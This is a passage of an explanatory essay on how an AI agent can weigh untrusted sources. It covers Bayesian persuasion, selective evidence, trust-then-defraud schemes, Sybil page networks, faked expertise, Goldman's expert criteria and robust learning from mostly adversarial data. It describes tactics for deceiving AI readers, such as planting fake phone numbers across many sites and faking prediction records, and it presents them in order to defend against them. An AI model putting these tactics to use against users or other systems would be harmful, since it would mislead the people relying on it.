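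Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to hear only a few facts. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every fact left out is no better than the worst one he hears. This keeps the buyer from being fooled, but only because he knows how the salesman chose the facts.

### Misleading a judge without lying

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how much a sender could gain by choosing what evidence to gather. Their example is a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and whom to question, but must report the results honestly.

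If he gathers no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always finds the truth, she convicts 30%. He does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

- All 30 guilty defendants get an incriminating result.
- Of the 70 innocent defendants, 30 get an incriminating result and 40 get a result that clears them.

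An incriminating result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough to convict. The judge convicts 60 people, half of them innocent. The prosecutor hasn't made a single false statement, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation and why.

He can't do better than 60%. Little explains the limit. A rational receiver's belief, averaged over all the messages she might get, must equal the belief she started with, because if she expected to become more convinced she should already have become so. Here the judge ends at 0% in 40 cases and at 50% in 60, which averages 30%. It follows that a deceiver can raise a belief to a given threshold in at most this share of cases:

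starting belief ÷ threshold

If the judge required 90% certainty, the prosecutor could get at most 33 of every hundred defendants convicted, and only about three of those 33 would be innocent. A stricter threshold is therefore a real defence, but it also leads the judge to acquit more guilty people when the evidence is honest but imperfect.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender can't gain more from any other form of communication, including lying. This depends on the judge knowing what the prosecutor is doing. If he could repeat a test in private until it came out as he wanted, he would have an incriminating result against everybody. The judge would know that and acquit everybody. He gets his 60% only because he has committed to reporting whatever he finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that such commitment is often realistic, since American prosecutors must disclose evidence that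 favours the accused and drug companies must register trials in advance, but Little thinks it is a stretch to assume it in most ordinary conversation.

The commitment doesn't have to be perfect. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank issues an official report with some probability, and otherwise a leader dictates what it publishes. For the prosecutor, this would mean sometimes controlling the laboratory. If he controls it in no more than three cases in seven, he can still get 60% by making the official tests more accurate. If he controls it more often, the judge stops believing the laboratory altogether.

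The prosecutor's plan is also fragile, because it aims for exactly 50%. If only 29% of defendants were guilty, the same investigation would leave the judge at 49%, and she would acquit everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the starting probability. Robertson gives the judge a particular dislike of convicting the innocent, and finds that persuasion then works less well and depends on the prosecutor knowing precisely how strong that dislike is. An AI would therefore benefit from keeping its thresholds secret. That is difficult for a public chatbot, because a deceiver can ask it the same question many times and see what changes the answer.

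### Why listening does not hurt an ideal agent

The judge convicts 30 innocent people because she listens to the prosecutor, but listening doesn't make her decisions worse on average. She is right about 40 innocent defendants and 30 guilty ones, or 70 in total. If she ignored him and acquitted everyone, she would still be right about 70, all of them innocent, and wrong about the 30 guilty ones. The investigation therefore benefits only the prosecutor.

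Any receiver who has a correct model of the source's strategy and updates correctly will do at least as well on average by listening as by ignoring the source, apart from the time it takes. She can always do what she would have done without the message, so she does something else only if she expects a better result given the message. Because her probabilities are correct, those expectations are right on average.

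The guarantee only compares listening to the source with ignoring it, so a receiver can still do much worse than she would have done with an honest source. It also holds on average rather than in each case, so it does not protect the 30 innocent people in prison.

### What goes wrong for real agents

The guarantee fails if the listener has a wrong model of the source. Suppose the judge thinks the prosecutor runs a single test that wrongly incriminates one innocent defendant in ten, so she takes an incriminating result to mean an 81% chance of guilt. In fact, he repeats the test until he gets the result he wants. She convicts all 100 defendants, though only 30 are guilty. If she had ignored him and acquitted everyone, she would have been right in 70 cases.

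Selected evidence causes the same problem when the receiver doesn't notice the selection. Suppose a good kettle pleases 90% of buyers and a bad one pleases 30%. A seller shows ten positive reviews. If they were picked at random, they would multiply the odds that the kettle is good by about 59,000. But if the seller picked the best ten out of a hundred, they are almost no evidence, because a bad kettle would nearly always have ten happy buyers too.

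The ideal receiver also has unlimited time to think, and she considers every possible state of the world and every strategy the source might be using. A commenter on *Bayesian persuasion*, a post that introduces Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to AI safety researchers, points out that listing all the possible states is usually impossible in practice. A real agent considers only some of the explanations for what it reads. If it hasn't considered that one person wrote all of the pages, correctly calculating the probabilities of the other explanations won't add that one.

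A clever source can make an ideal agent believe false things more often than an honest one would. But the agent knows how often to expect this, and on average it does no worse than if it had refused to listen. A real agent, however, can become confident of something false, stay confident, and lose more by listening than by ignoring everybody. Most deceptive tactics work by giving the receiver a wrong model of the source.

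### Earning trust in order to spend it

A deceiver can tell the truth for a long time and then lie once, when lying is profitable. Suppose a comparison website tells a purchasing AI which supplier is cheapest, and each true report costs the site's owner $2 in research. After 50 correct reports, the AI is ready to place a $5,000 order through the site, and the owner directs the payment to a fake supplier. He has spent $100 to gain $5,000. If each true report saved the AI $10, its $500 in savings covers only a tenth of its loss.

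Whether the AI should have placed the order depends on what its model of the site includes. Suppose the order would have saved $200 if the site had been honest. A simple AI estimates the site's reliability from its record. It adds one imaginary correct report and one imaginary incorrect report to the 50 correct ones, which gives 51 out of 52, or 98%. The order's expected gain is then about $100, so the AI places it.

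A more careful AI starts by assuming that 90% of such sites are honest and accurate, 5% are guessing and right half the time, and 5% belong to patient fraudsters. Fifty correct reports practically rule out guessing, but they don't distinguish an honest site from a patient fraudster, because both would have told the truth 50 times. The AI therefore concludes that there is about a 95% chance the site is honest and a 5% chance it belongs to a fraudster. With those probabilities, the order has an expected loss of about $74, so the AI declines it.

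Information about motive and opportunity would help. The fraud is profitable only because the order is worth more than the $100 the owner spent on earning trust, so the AI could refuse to risk more than $100 on the site's word. But a million readers can trust the site because of the same good record, and a fraudster who takes $100 from each of them still makes a large profit. This makes it hard for any single reader to set a safe limit.

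People who care about their reputation may give distorted reports even when nobody plans to steal. In the models that Little reviews, an expert who doesn't know the answer will often guess, because admitting ignorance would make him look incompetent. When the audience already holds a strong belief, an expert may also repeat it rather than risk seeming wrong. An AI that rewards sources for agreeing with it will get more of these distorted reports.

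### One liar with many names

New websites and accounts cost very little, so one person can pose as many people. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. The deceiver will try to hide the copying by varying the wording, the publication dates and even a few irrelevant facts.

An AI that can't detect the copying can still limit the damage by allowing for the possibility. Suppose it thinks that if a claim were false, there would be a 5% chance of someone creating a whole set of pages to promote it. The likelihood ratio for all those pages together can't exceed 1/0.05, or 20, even if there are a million of them. They could raise the claim's probability from 1% to at most about 17%. To get past that limit, the AI needs evidence that would be hard for one person to produce, such as agreement from organisations that existed long before anyone had a reason to lie.

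The 5% has to vary by subject. Few people would build a network of websites to misstate the height of a minor hill, but faking the phone number of a large cruise company is worth the trouble.

### Imitating expertise

Porter (2024), in *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness*, describes how manipulators win over reasonably careful people. He draws on research that found people look for ability, goodwill and integrity when deciding whom to trust, and shows how to fake each one.

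A deceiver can seem competent by inviting the audience to check a claim. In 2015 the American broadcaster Alex Jones claimed that the US government had used bombs that turn people gay against its own troops, and told new listeners to search for the story. Those who did would find BBC and Guardian reports that the Pentagon had once tried to create such a weapon, but not that anyone had used it. A listener in a hurry could easily confuse the two claims. Porter adds that people remember a shocking claim that turns out to be right far better than a correct weather forecast. Jones also sent listeners to sites run by his supporters, so some of the apparent confirmation was not independent.

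The Flat Earth Society's forum has calculations meant to show that nobody could photograph Chicago from the Michigan shore if the Earth were round, followed by a photograph of Chicago taken from there. Readers can check the arithmetic and even take the picture themselves, but the mistake is in the premise, which they usually accept without checking. An AI that follows a source's suggestions about how to verify its claims can be deceived the same way, so it should choose its own tests.

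Credentials can mislead too. Robert Malone, a doctor who did early work on mRNA technology, has claimed to have invented it and has used that claim to cast doubt on vaccines. Other specialists say many people developed the vaccines together. Manipulators without credentials can tell the audience that credentials don't matter. They show goodwill by flattering their followers or promising to protect them, and integrity by telling emotional stories about their sacrifices.

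Economists' work on costly signals helps an AI decide which signs of expertise deserve attention. A sign separates experts from impostors only if it costs an impostor more than being believed is worth, and an expert less. A medical degree may pass this test, but a confident tone doesn't, and neither does technical vocabulary, which a language model can now produce for almost nothing.

### Discrediting honest sources

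A deceiver who has gained trust can use it to protect a lie. Suppose he persuades a listener that newspapers always deny a claim, whether or not it is true. When a newspaper then publishes a correction, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener's belief doesn't change. If he persuades the listener that newspapers deny the claim mainly when it is true, each correction strengthens the belief. The listener may be updating correctly, but from a false model of the newspapers.

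Porter uses this to explain why fact-checking sometimes fails. He cites a 2010 experiment in which some corrections strengthened the beliefs they were meant to correct, but also evidence that fact-checks often work. When a manipulator caused the false belief, Porter recommends what he calls trust undercutting, which targets the listener's trust in the manipulator rather than the particular claim.

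This seems right, but to the listener it can look just like what the manipulator did, because each side says the other is lying. To tell them apart, an AI needs evidence about them from somewhere else. It should also be suspicious of a source that spends much of its time explaining why nobody else should be heard, since comparison with other sources is less likely to hurt an accurate one.

### Should an agent ever reward a lie?

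Some people interested in AI alignment have proposed that an ideal agent should never reward others for lying to it. People would then have no reason to try to deceive it.

In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for $5 and promises to return a fortune. If the fortune is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify paying, and he can always name a bigger number. *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior* notes that such an offer may be a real opportunity or an attempt to exploit the agent. Most people can tell the two apart to some extent, but it isn't clear how to turn that skill into a formal rule. One partial answer is for the agent's belief in the promise to fall at least as fast as the promised sum rises, since the stranger can promise a large sum as easily as a small one. Raising the sum would then not make the offer more attractive. But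 the agent would also turn down the rare stranger who really did have a fortune to give away.

Applied strictly, the proposal would stop an agent from ever rewarding a lie, so it would have to turn down good deals. Suppose the $5,000 order from the comparison site would save $500 instead of $200. With a 95% chance that the site is honest, the careful AI has an expected gain of about $210 and should place the order, even though about one time in 19 it will hand $5,000 to a fraudster. An agent that followed the strict rule would refuse, giving up $210 on average each time. The rule would do more harm in a court, which would have to convict everyone who denied a charge to make sure that no false denial ever succeeded. The rule also needs an exception for deception that the agent has asked for, as when a company hires security testers to trick its own staff.

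A better argument for the proposal is that rewarding fraud attracts more of it. The guarantee that listening does no harm assumes the source's strategy is fixed, but an agent that deals with many people affects which strategies they choose. If easy money raised the share of patient fraudsters among sites with perfect records from 5% to just over 9%, the expected gain on a $500 saving would disappear. The AI should therefore count the fraud it encourages among the harms of trusting people, which will often mean accepting some risk of being cheated, but less than it would accept in a single deal.

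The AI can also make fraud less profitable. Random checks before payment would, on their own, deter a fraudster who spends $100 for a chance at $5,000 only if they caught more than 98% of attempts. A deposit of $4,900, which the site loses if the goods never arrive, would remove the profit and cost an honest site very little. But deposits work only when somebody eventually finds out whether the claim was true, which is easy with a missing delivery and much harder with the care worker's claim about bedtimes.

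## Judging knowledge one does not yet have

An AI often can't recognise a false answer, because it asked the question in order to learn the answer. It needs a standard to compare claims with, and a language model learned its standards from the same books and web pages that contain false claims. If it prefers journal articles to blogs, it does so because of what people wrote about them.

Plato described a version of this difficulty in the *Meno*. Meno asks Socrates how he will search for something he doesn't know at all, and how he will recognise it if he finds it. In a passage that Haslanger quotes in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, Socrates turns this into a paradox by saying that nobody can search for what he knows, because he has no need to, or for what he doesn't know, because he can't tell what to look for. The question about searching is usually easy to answer. Rivlin didn't know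 Royal Caribbean's number, but he knew he was looking for a number that the company answers. Recognising it was harder, because the man who picked up the phone claimed to be from the company.

Philosophers call the general difficulty the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* traces it to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus and states it as two questions: which claims are true, and how can we tell? We seem to need an answer to each before we can answer the other. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm saw only three responses. Particularists start from some claims they take to be true and derive a test from them. Methodists start from a test and use it to pick out the true claims. Sceptics say neither question has an answer. Chisholm thought all three beg the question, and he chose particularism because it at least lets inquiry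 make progress.

The truth-discovery programs described earlier face the same circular problem, and they start by assuming that the majority is usually right. Another approach in the encyclopedia starts from everything a person currently believes, then drops, adds and reweighs beliefs until the whole set gives the best explanation. This could work well for an AI whose errors are scattered, because each error will clash with many truths, but it works badly if somebody has planted errors that support each other.

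### Two experts who disagree

In another of Plato's dialogues, the *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, studied a modern version in which a novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no reliable opinion of his own. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that the novice can try to settle the issue himself or judge the experts, and that the first is unpromising because they have so much more training. Goldman therefore lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use to judge the experts. An AI reading two medical websites could use all five, but a liar who runs one of the sites might be able to fake the evidence if he knows medicine, has money and has read Goldman's list.

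A novice can start with the experts' arguments, but most of the premises will be esoteric, Goldman's term for statements whose truth only experts can judge. A novice who can't follow the argument can still watch the debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never replies, Goldman takes that as an inconclusive sign that the first knows more. He warns that quick, smooth answers may come from coaching. I expect the sign to be less reliable than he suggests when one expert is lying.

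A liar can always answer an objection by inventing a study, even when an honest expert has no reply because nobody has found one yet. PERITIA's *Watch Dan Sperber on Trust versus Argument* says that arguments may impress or intimidate an audience even if it can't assess them.

Goldman's next kind of evidence is agreement from other experts. Copies add nothing, as the earlier examples showed. More exactly, Goldman holds that a second expert's agreement counts only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. A disciple who sides with his guru 80% of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong, adds nothing, even though he sometimes dissents. The second expert's agreement does count if she ran her own experiment, or if she examined the first expert's reasons and looked for flaws he had missed. The AI therefore has to know how she reached her view, but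 a liar who invents supporters can also invent experiments for them.

The novice can also ask what other experts think of these two, or look at their credentials. Goldman treats a credential as another form of agreement, because examiners pass people who have mastered the methods and beliefs they consider basic, so even a college of astrology could award genuine diplomas. Checking a medical degree with the university will expose an impostor, but it won't show whether a qualified doctor is lying.

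Interests and biases are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is a good reason to discount the companies' favourable results, though it doesn't prove dishonesty, since companies may choose to fund studies of their most promising drugs. A liar will hide the funding, perhaps behind a charity with a neutral name, so finding an interest is a stronger reason to doubt a source than finding none is to trust it.

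Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. Novices can check some of an expert's answers because a statement that only experts can judge today can become obvious later. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Few people can judge it now, but anyone there will be able to on the day. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. A liar can't fake this kind of evidence as easily as the others, because the driver can see whether the car starts. But the novice often can't get the record, as when a juror hears a witness for the first time, and a good record on one question may be weak evidence of reliability on another.

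### Answers that are easier to check than to find

An AI can check some answers without trusting the person who gave them. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 could mean trying 23 prime numbers in turn by hand. If a stranger suggests 83 and 97, a single multiplication confirms the answer, even if the stranger is a habitual liar. This answers Meno for such questions, because the AI can recognise a solution that it could not easily have found.

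The same is true of a completed sudoku or a mathematical proof written so that a computer can check every step. Computer code can be checked only partly, since a program can pass every test and still do something harmful that no test covers. One proposal for harder questions, called debate, has rival AIs point out each other's mistakes to a weaker judge.

Many important claims can't be checked this way. For example, no calculation can show whether a resident likes an early bedtime. It is also often easier to check a claim that something exists than a claim that it doesn't. A source who says there is a cheaper flight can point to it, but if he says there isn't one, the AI has to trust that he searched properly.

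### Waiting for predictions

An AI can use predictions to test a source on questions the AI could not have answered itself, but only once the outcome is known, which is too late for someone who has to choose a treatment today. A fraudster can also fake a record of correct predictions. For example, he opens 1,024 accounts and has half of them predict that a share price will rise tomorrow and half that it will fall. The next day he abandons the accounts that were wrong and splits the rest the same way. After ten days he advertises the one remaining account, which has been right ten times in a row.

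Goldman notes that lucky guesses are much less likely when a question has many possible answers, as with the steps needed to land a spacecraft on the moon. On questions with a thousand equally likely answers, the fraudster would need a million accounts to be sure that one of them got two in a row right. The AI should therefore prefer detailed predictions to yes-or-no ones, and should ask how many other predictions the same person made.

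### Consistency and observation

An AI can also compare a claim with what it already believes. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, says this takes "anchors, not answers". A student who doesn't know how a particular battery works can still reject the claim that it produces more energy than went into it, because she knows that energy is conserved.

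When two beliefs contradict each other, at least one is false, but the contradiction doesn't show which. If an AI checks new claims against a false belief, it will reject true claims that contradict that belief. A consistent story can still be false, but a lie becomes harder to keep consistent as it involves more records that other people control. Someone who invents a ferry accident has to account for the harbour log, the hospital admissions and the ferry's arrival in port that evening.

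Observation gives an AI evidence that doesn't depend on what people say. Goldman tentatively suggests that young children may learn to trust people this way. A child sees the cat, sees that her father is looking at it too, and hears him say that it is furry. After many such cases, she has evidence that people usually talk about things they are in a position to know. A model trained only on text can't make that comparison, but one that has a camera or can run a program and look at the result could.

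An AI can't observe the past or other people's minds, and what it does observe can be ambiguous. The AI in the care home could record that the bedroom lights go out at seven, but if the staff turn them off, it has learned about the staff rather than the residents.

### Starting from a few trusted sources

A *trusted seed* is a small set of data or sources known to be good, which the AI uses to judge the rest. This method is close to Chisholm's particularism. The seed provides the outside information that truth discovery needs when most sources might be hostile.

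Goldman explains how a novice might build on a small set of trusted sources. Once he has verified a few experts by their track records, he can reasonably infer that the people they trained have similar knowledge, and he can ask the experts about others in the field. A hospital's AI might start with a few pharmacists whose advice has held up for years, and extend some trust to the reference books they use.

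Each recommendation adds a chance of error. If each has a 95% chance of being sound, a chain of ten has only about a 60% chance of being sound throughout. The pharmacists' knowledge is also limited to their subject, and they may share a mistake they all learned as students. Somebody has to choose the seed, and a liar who gets into it will do far more damage than one outside.

### Carrying trust over to questions nobody can check

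Most of these methods test a source on questions the AI can check, so that it can trust the source on questions it can't. Suppose a health website has made 40 claims that the AI can check, such as which foods contain vitamin C, and 38 of them are right. The site also says that a certain supplement improves memory, which the AI can't check and to which it had given a 10% chance. Before looking at the record, it thought the site might be one of three kinds:

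| Kind of site | Share before the checks | Right on checkable claims | Says the supplement works if it does | Says it works if it doesn't | Share after the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 72% | 95% | 95% | 5% | 90% |
| Careless | 20% | 60% | 60% | 40% | Almost 0% |
| Selective liar | 8% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

If the AI assumed that the site is 95% accurate about everything, the likelihood ratio would be 19, and the AI's belief that the supplement works would rise from 10% to 68%. But a good record doesn't rule out a patient fraudster, as the comparison website showed, and here the odds are still nine to one that the site is careful rather than lying. Allowing for the liar, the site has a 95.5% chance of recommending the supplement if it works and a 14.5% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 6.6, which raises the AI's belief to only 42%.

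Checking another 4,000 facts about vitamins would not help. Even if a careful site never made mistakes, a 10% chance that this site lies selectively would limit the ratio to 10.

Checking a question that the liar had a reason to lie about would help. Suppose the AI obtains an unpublished trial of another product from the same company. If the site recommended that product and the trial shows it doesn't work, the chance that the site is careful drops from 90% to about 31%. If the site said the product doesn't work and the trial confirms this, the AI can rule out this liar, who recommends everything. If the site recommended the product and the trial shows it works, the AI learns almost nothing, because both kinds of site would have recommended it. A cleverer liar might criticise a minor product to protect the profitable one, so the best claims to check are those that are worth a lot to the source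 and that the source thinks nobody can test.

### Who is speaking, and what they say

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, some directed at the source and others at the content.

Vigilance towards the source means judging whether a speaker is competent and benevolent, that is, whether she has real information and intends to share it. This judgment can vary with the situation. For example, a speaker may be reliable about Japanese prints except when she is selling one.

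Vigilance towards the content means judging whether a claim is believable, whoever makes it. A logical proof is believable even from a liar, and nobody should believe a person who says aloud, "I am mute". Most claims fall between these extremes, and the hearer has to compare them with background beliefs that may be wrong. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy, whom you trust, tells you he is 22. Since medical training takes many years, you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief that Gil is a doctor.

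An AI needs to check both the content of a claim and its source. Checking content might catch the lie on the supplement site, whose record is excellent, if the AI knows enough about how memory works. When a stranger reports something ordinary and unverifiable, the AI can only check the source. Neither kind of check is reliable. Sperber and colleagues report that people are poor at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even with training or when the liars are three years old. They add that many reputations spread only because they are already widespread.

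They also point out a problem with rules like Diller's, which tell a hearer to believe people unless something seems wrong. A hearer who checks only when circumstances call for it must already be watching for those circumstances. They compare this to walking through a crowd, where people trust each other not to collide but still watch each other a little. An AI could likewise run Diller's quick first-stage check on every claim.

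### Text without a speaker

Checking a source assumes that a person is making the claim. The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) argues that text from a language model lacks what makes a person's word valuable. People stake some of their reputation on what they assert, and others can question them and trace the claim back to whoever first made it. In the essay's example, Carol says that Alice is a liar and Bob says she is a cheat. Questioning them would reveal that both are relying on Eve. If a reader has only a page of machine-written text saying that people distrust Alice, there is no one to question.

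The essay says this holds even if language models turn out to have minds, because the text still isn't the testimony of the person who posted it. That seems right for unsigned pages, but too strong as a general rule. A doctor who checks a machine's draft and publishes it under her own name stakes her reputation on it. Researchers can also measure a model's error rate, whereas most readers don't know how often a stranger is wrong.

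Language models also make it easy to fake signs of expertise, such as careful prose and a list of references. Kubsch argues that a model's fluent, confident prose looks trustworthy whether or not it is, so readers have to rely on the content. His argument is theoretical, but he cites Ghareeb and colleagues (2026), who checked research proposals that a leading model had drafted without grounding in the literature and found that it had made up 44.5% of the references. An AI that judged those proposals by their number of references would rate them highly, but it could quickly find the problem by looking the references up. When an AI can't look up a claim, it needs to know where the text came from, starting with whether any identifiable person vouches for it.

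### Knowledge without proof

Some philosophers would say that Meno asks for too much. According to reliabilism, a view Goldman helped develop, a true belief can be knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't show that the process is reliable. If honest, well-informed parents tell their child that water freezes, she knows it, even if she has never checked their record. Similarly, a model trained on mostly accurate text could have a lot of knowledge without first proving that its standards are sound.

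This may answer the sceptic, but it doesn't tell a designer what to build. Suppose two copies of an AI both believe whichever phone number appears on the most web pages. One searches a web that nobody has tampered with, and the other searches it after scammers have planted their numbers. The rule is reliable only for the first copy, and neither copy can tell from the rule which situation it is in. The rule may also become less reliable once millions of people use the AI, because scammers then have more reason to plant numbers.

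The designer can at least test the AI with questions whose answers she knows and the AI doesn't. If it gets 95% of them right, she has good evidence of its accuracy on similar questions. But a scammer has little reason to lie about the boiling point of water, so her test also needs questions where someone could profit from a false answer.

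## Learning when much of the data is hostile

A designer who writes test questions has to guess which subjects a liar cares about, and truth-discovery programs are built on the assumption that most sources are honest. Some computer scientists have asked what a program can learn without relying on either. In their model, a fraction α (alpha) of the data is genuine, and an adversary writes the rest. The adversary can read the genuine data, knows exactly how the program works, and can coordinate thousands of accounts. A method succeeds only if it works no matter what the adversary writes.

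An AI that meets this standard doesn't need a model of the liar, so the liar can't exploit a wrong one, and it doesn't need to keep its rules secret. The standard also covers honest mistakes, because the adversary's share includes everything that isn't genuine, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Honest mistakes can outnumber correct answers. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) mentions that more than 60% of people confidently gave the wrong answer when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

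### Estimating one number

Suppose an AI is estimating the usual taxi fare from an airport to a cruise port. Nine honest travellers report paying $36, $38, $39, $40, $40, $40, $41, $42 and $44, for a mean of $40. If a taxi company adds one false report of $4,000, the mean jumps to $436. With a different number, the company could have set the mean to any figure above $36.

The median, the middle value when the reports are in order, stays at $40. Eight false reports can raise it only to $44, the highest fare anyone really paid. With nine, half the reports are false, and the median is halfway between $44 and whatever number the company chooses.

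Medians work less well when each report contains many numbers. Suppose travellers send in price lists with 10,000 items, and honest prices for each item follow a bell curve around the true average, typically differing from it by about $1. If a tenth of the lists are false, with every price far too high, the median for each item will be only about 14 cents too high. But these errors are all in the same direction, so they add up to about $1,400 over the whole list.

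### Why no program can pick out a genuine minority

Now suppose only a third of the fare reports are genuine. The AI receives ten reports of around $25, ten of around $40 and ten of around $60. The adversary wrote two of these groups by copying the honest reports and shifting them all up or down by a fixed amount, so all three groups have the same size and spread.

The AI would have received the same thirty reports whichever group is genuine. A program that answers $40 when $40 is right will therefore also answer $40 when the true fare is $25. Choosing a group at random would be right a third of the time, and no program can be guaranteed to do better. In truth discovery on yes-or-no questions, the reports would likewise be the same whichever group is genuine.

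But the adversary can create only a limited number of equally convincing fake groups, because each must be as large as the genuine one. If a fraction α of the data is genuine, the data can contain at most 1/α separate groups of that size, including the genuine one. When a third of the data is genuine, for example, there is room for only two fakes.

### A short list and a few trusted facts

In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant used this limit to show that a program can learn a lot even when most of its data is false. They studied two ways around the symmetry.

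In *list-decodable learning*, an idea from 2008, the program returns a list of answers instead of one. It succeeds if the list has at most m answers and at least one is within a small distance ε of the truth. In the taxi fare example, the list would be $25, $40 and $60.

Charikar and colleagues introduced the *semi-verified model*, in which the program also receives a few data points that are known to be genuine. For example, one trusted receipt for $41 would be enough to choose $40 from the list. The number of verified points needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number of verified points.

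Their main result for averages applies to data with any number of dimensions, such as the 10,000 items on the price lists. They measure error as the straight-line distance between two lists, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If σ is how far genuine data typically spreads in any one direction, the program can return about 1/α candidates, and one of them will be within roughly this distance of the truth:

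σ × √(log(2/α)/α)

The logarithm is natural, and the formula leaves out a constant. If at least 51% of the data is genuine, the program needs to return only one answer.

Suppose only a tenth of the price lists are genuine, and σ is $1. The program needs at least 100,000 lists, 10,000 of them genuine. It returns about ten candidates, and if the missing constant is 1, the best is within about 5.5 of the true average. A single genuine list would typically be 100 away, because its small errors on 10,000 items add up. An AI that averaged only verified lists would need about 330 of them to get as close. A few verified lists would be enough to choose among the ten candidates, provided the candidates are far apart.

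The guarantee isn't always useful. For a program that learns to sort items into two classes, Charikar and colleagues' general bound allows a larger error than the program would make by giving every item a 50% chance of being in each class.

### How the algorithm limits the damage

An ordinary program fits one answer to all the data, so a single extreme report can move that answer a long way. Charikar and colleagues' program instead fits a separate answer to each report. It encloses all the answers in an ellipse and adds a penalty for the ellipse's size, which discourages answers that are far apart. A false report can affect the answers for honest reports only by changing the shape of the ellipse.

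The program then looks for reports that stretch the ellipse too much. For each report, it checks whether an average of the answers from many other reports (at least half the number of genuine reports) would fit that report almost as well as its own answer does. A genuine report usually passes because many others resemble it. The program reduces the weight of any report that fails, then fits everything again. Once the ellipse is small enough, the program sorts the answers into clusters, repeats the process within each cluster, and returns one candidate from each.

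False reports that resemble the genuine ones do little harm. Those that differ greatly lose their weight unless there are enough of them to form a large group, which can add a false candidate to the list but can't remove the true one.

### The price of greater accuracy

Ten years of work on these methods produced faster algorithms and extended them to other problems, but even the best candidate on the list was often a long way from the truth. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, asked whether a longer list could fix this. They proved that for bell-curve data with a spread of 1 in every direction, a program can get within any distance ε of the truth if its list has about this many entries:

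exp(log²(1/α)/ε²)

They also proved that no method can work with a much shorter list. They were the first to show that the list's length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

The longer list grows very quickly as the required accuracy increases, although Chen and colleagues describe it as "slightly larger". If a quarter of the data is genuine and the constant that the formula leaves out is 1, the program needs about 2,200 candidates to get within half a spread of the truth, and an 84-digit number of candidates to get within a tenth of a spread.

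The list is so long because the adversary can add data that makes many nearby centres equally plausible. A possible centre stays on the list if the data around it is dense enough everywhere to contain a genuine cluster of the right size.

Nobody could read such a list, but the number of verified points needed depends on the logarithm of its length, which is only about 192. To get within a tenth of a spread, the AI would need around 19,000 verified points however many dimensions there are, whereas averaging verified points alone would take a million with 10,000 dimensions. But the program has to build the list first, and its running time grows even faster than the list does. The data contains enough information to reach that accuracy, but no computer could extract it this way.

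### Finding the honest raters

Companies often pay many people online to label data for AI systems, and some workers answer carelessly or try to cheat. Suppose 100 workers are labelling emails as fraudulent or honest, and only 20 are reliable. Assume for now that those 20 never make mistakes.

If 85 workers agree on a label and at most 80 workers are liars, at least five of the 85 must be reliable, so the label is right. If only 70 agree, they could all be lying, so the AI asks a trusted expert and dismisses everyone who gave the wrong label. Zeng and Shen call this a "win-win" argument. Either the liars agree on a false label and many of them are dismissed when the expert checks it, or they answer correctly to avoid dismissal and the AI gets the right label. The method can work even when 80% of the workers are adversaries, and the number of expert checks doesn't grow with the number of emails.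 Reliable workers can make occasional mistakes, but if they are only 20% of the crowd, their error rate has to be below 1.25%.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies a manager who wants to find the best items in a large collection when each rater can judge only a few. Testing raters on questions with known answers wouldn't always help, because some tasks, such as translating a paragraph, have many equally good answers. The method relies on agreement among raters. Reliable raters roughly agree about which items are better, so they form one large group. If they make up a fraction α of all raters, there can be at most 1/α groups of that size. The manager rates a few random items herself and chooses the group that agrees with her most.

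Two raters usually have no items in common, so the program can't compare them directly. It fills in the missing ratings by looking for a simple pattern that fits the ratings it has. The manager rates last, so that nobody can adapt their lies to her choices.

The number of items each person has to judge doesn't grow with the size of the collection, but it can still be large. If α is the share of raters who are reliable, β is the share of items the manager wants to keep, and ε is the average loss of quality she will accept, each rater has to judge a number of items proportional to 1/(βα³ε⁴). Suppose half the raters are reliable, the manager wants the better half of the items, and she will accept an average loss of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the constants are 1, each rater has to judge about 10,000 items, and the manager about 150. Halving the share of reliable raters would require each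 rater to judge eight times as many items. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number for raters could probably be reduced, but they show that the number for the manager is close to the minimum.

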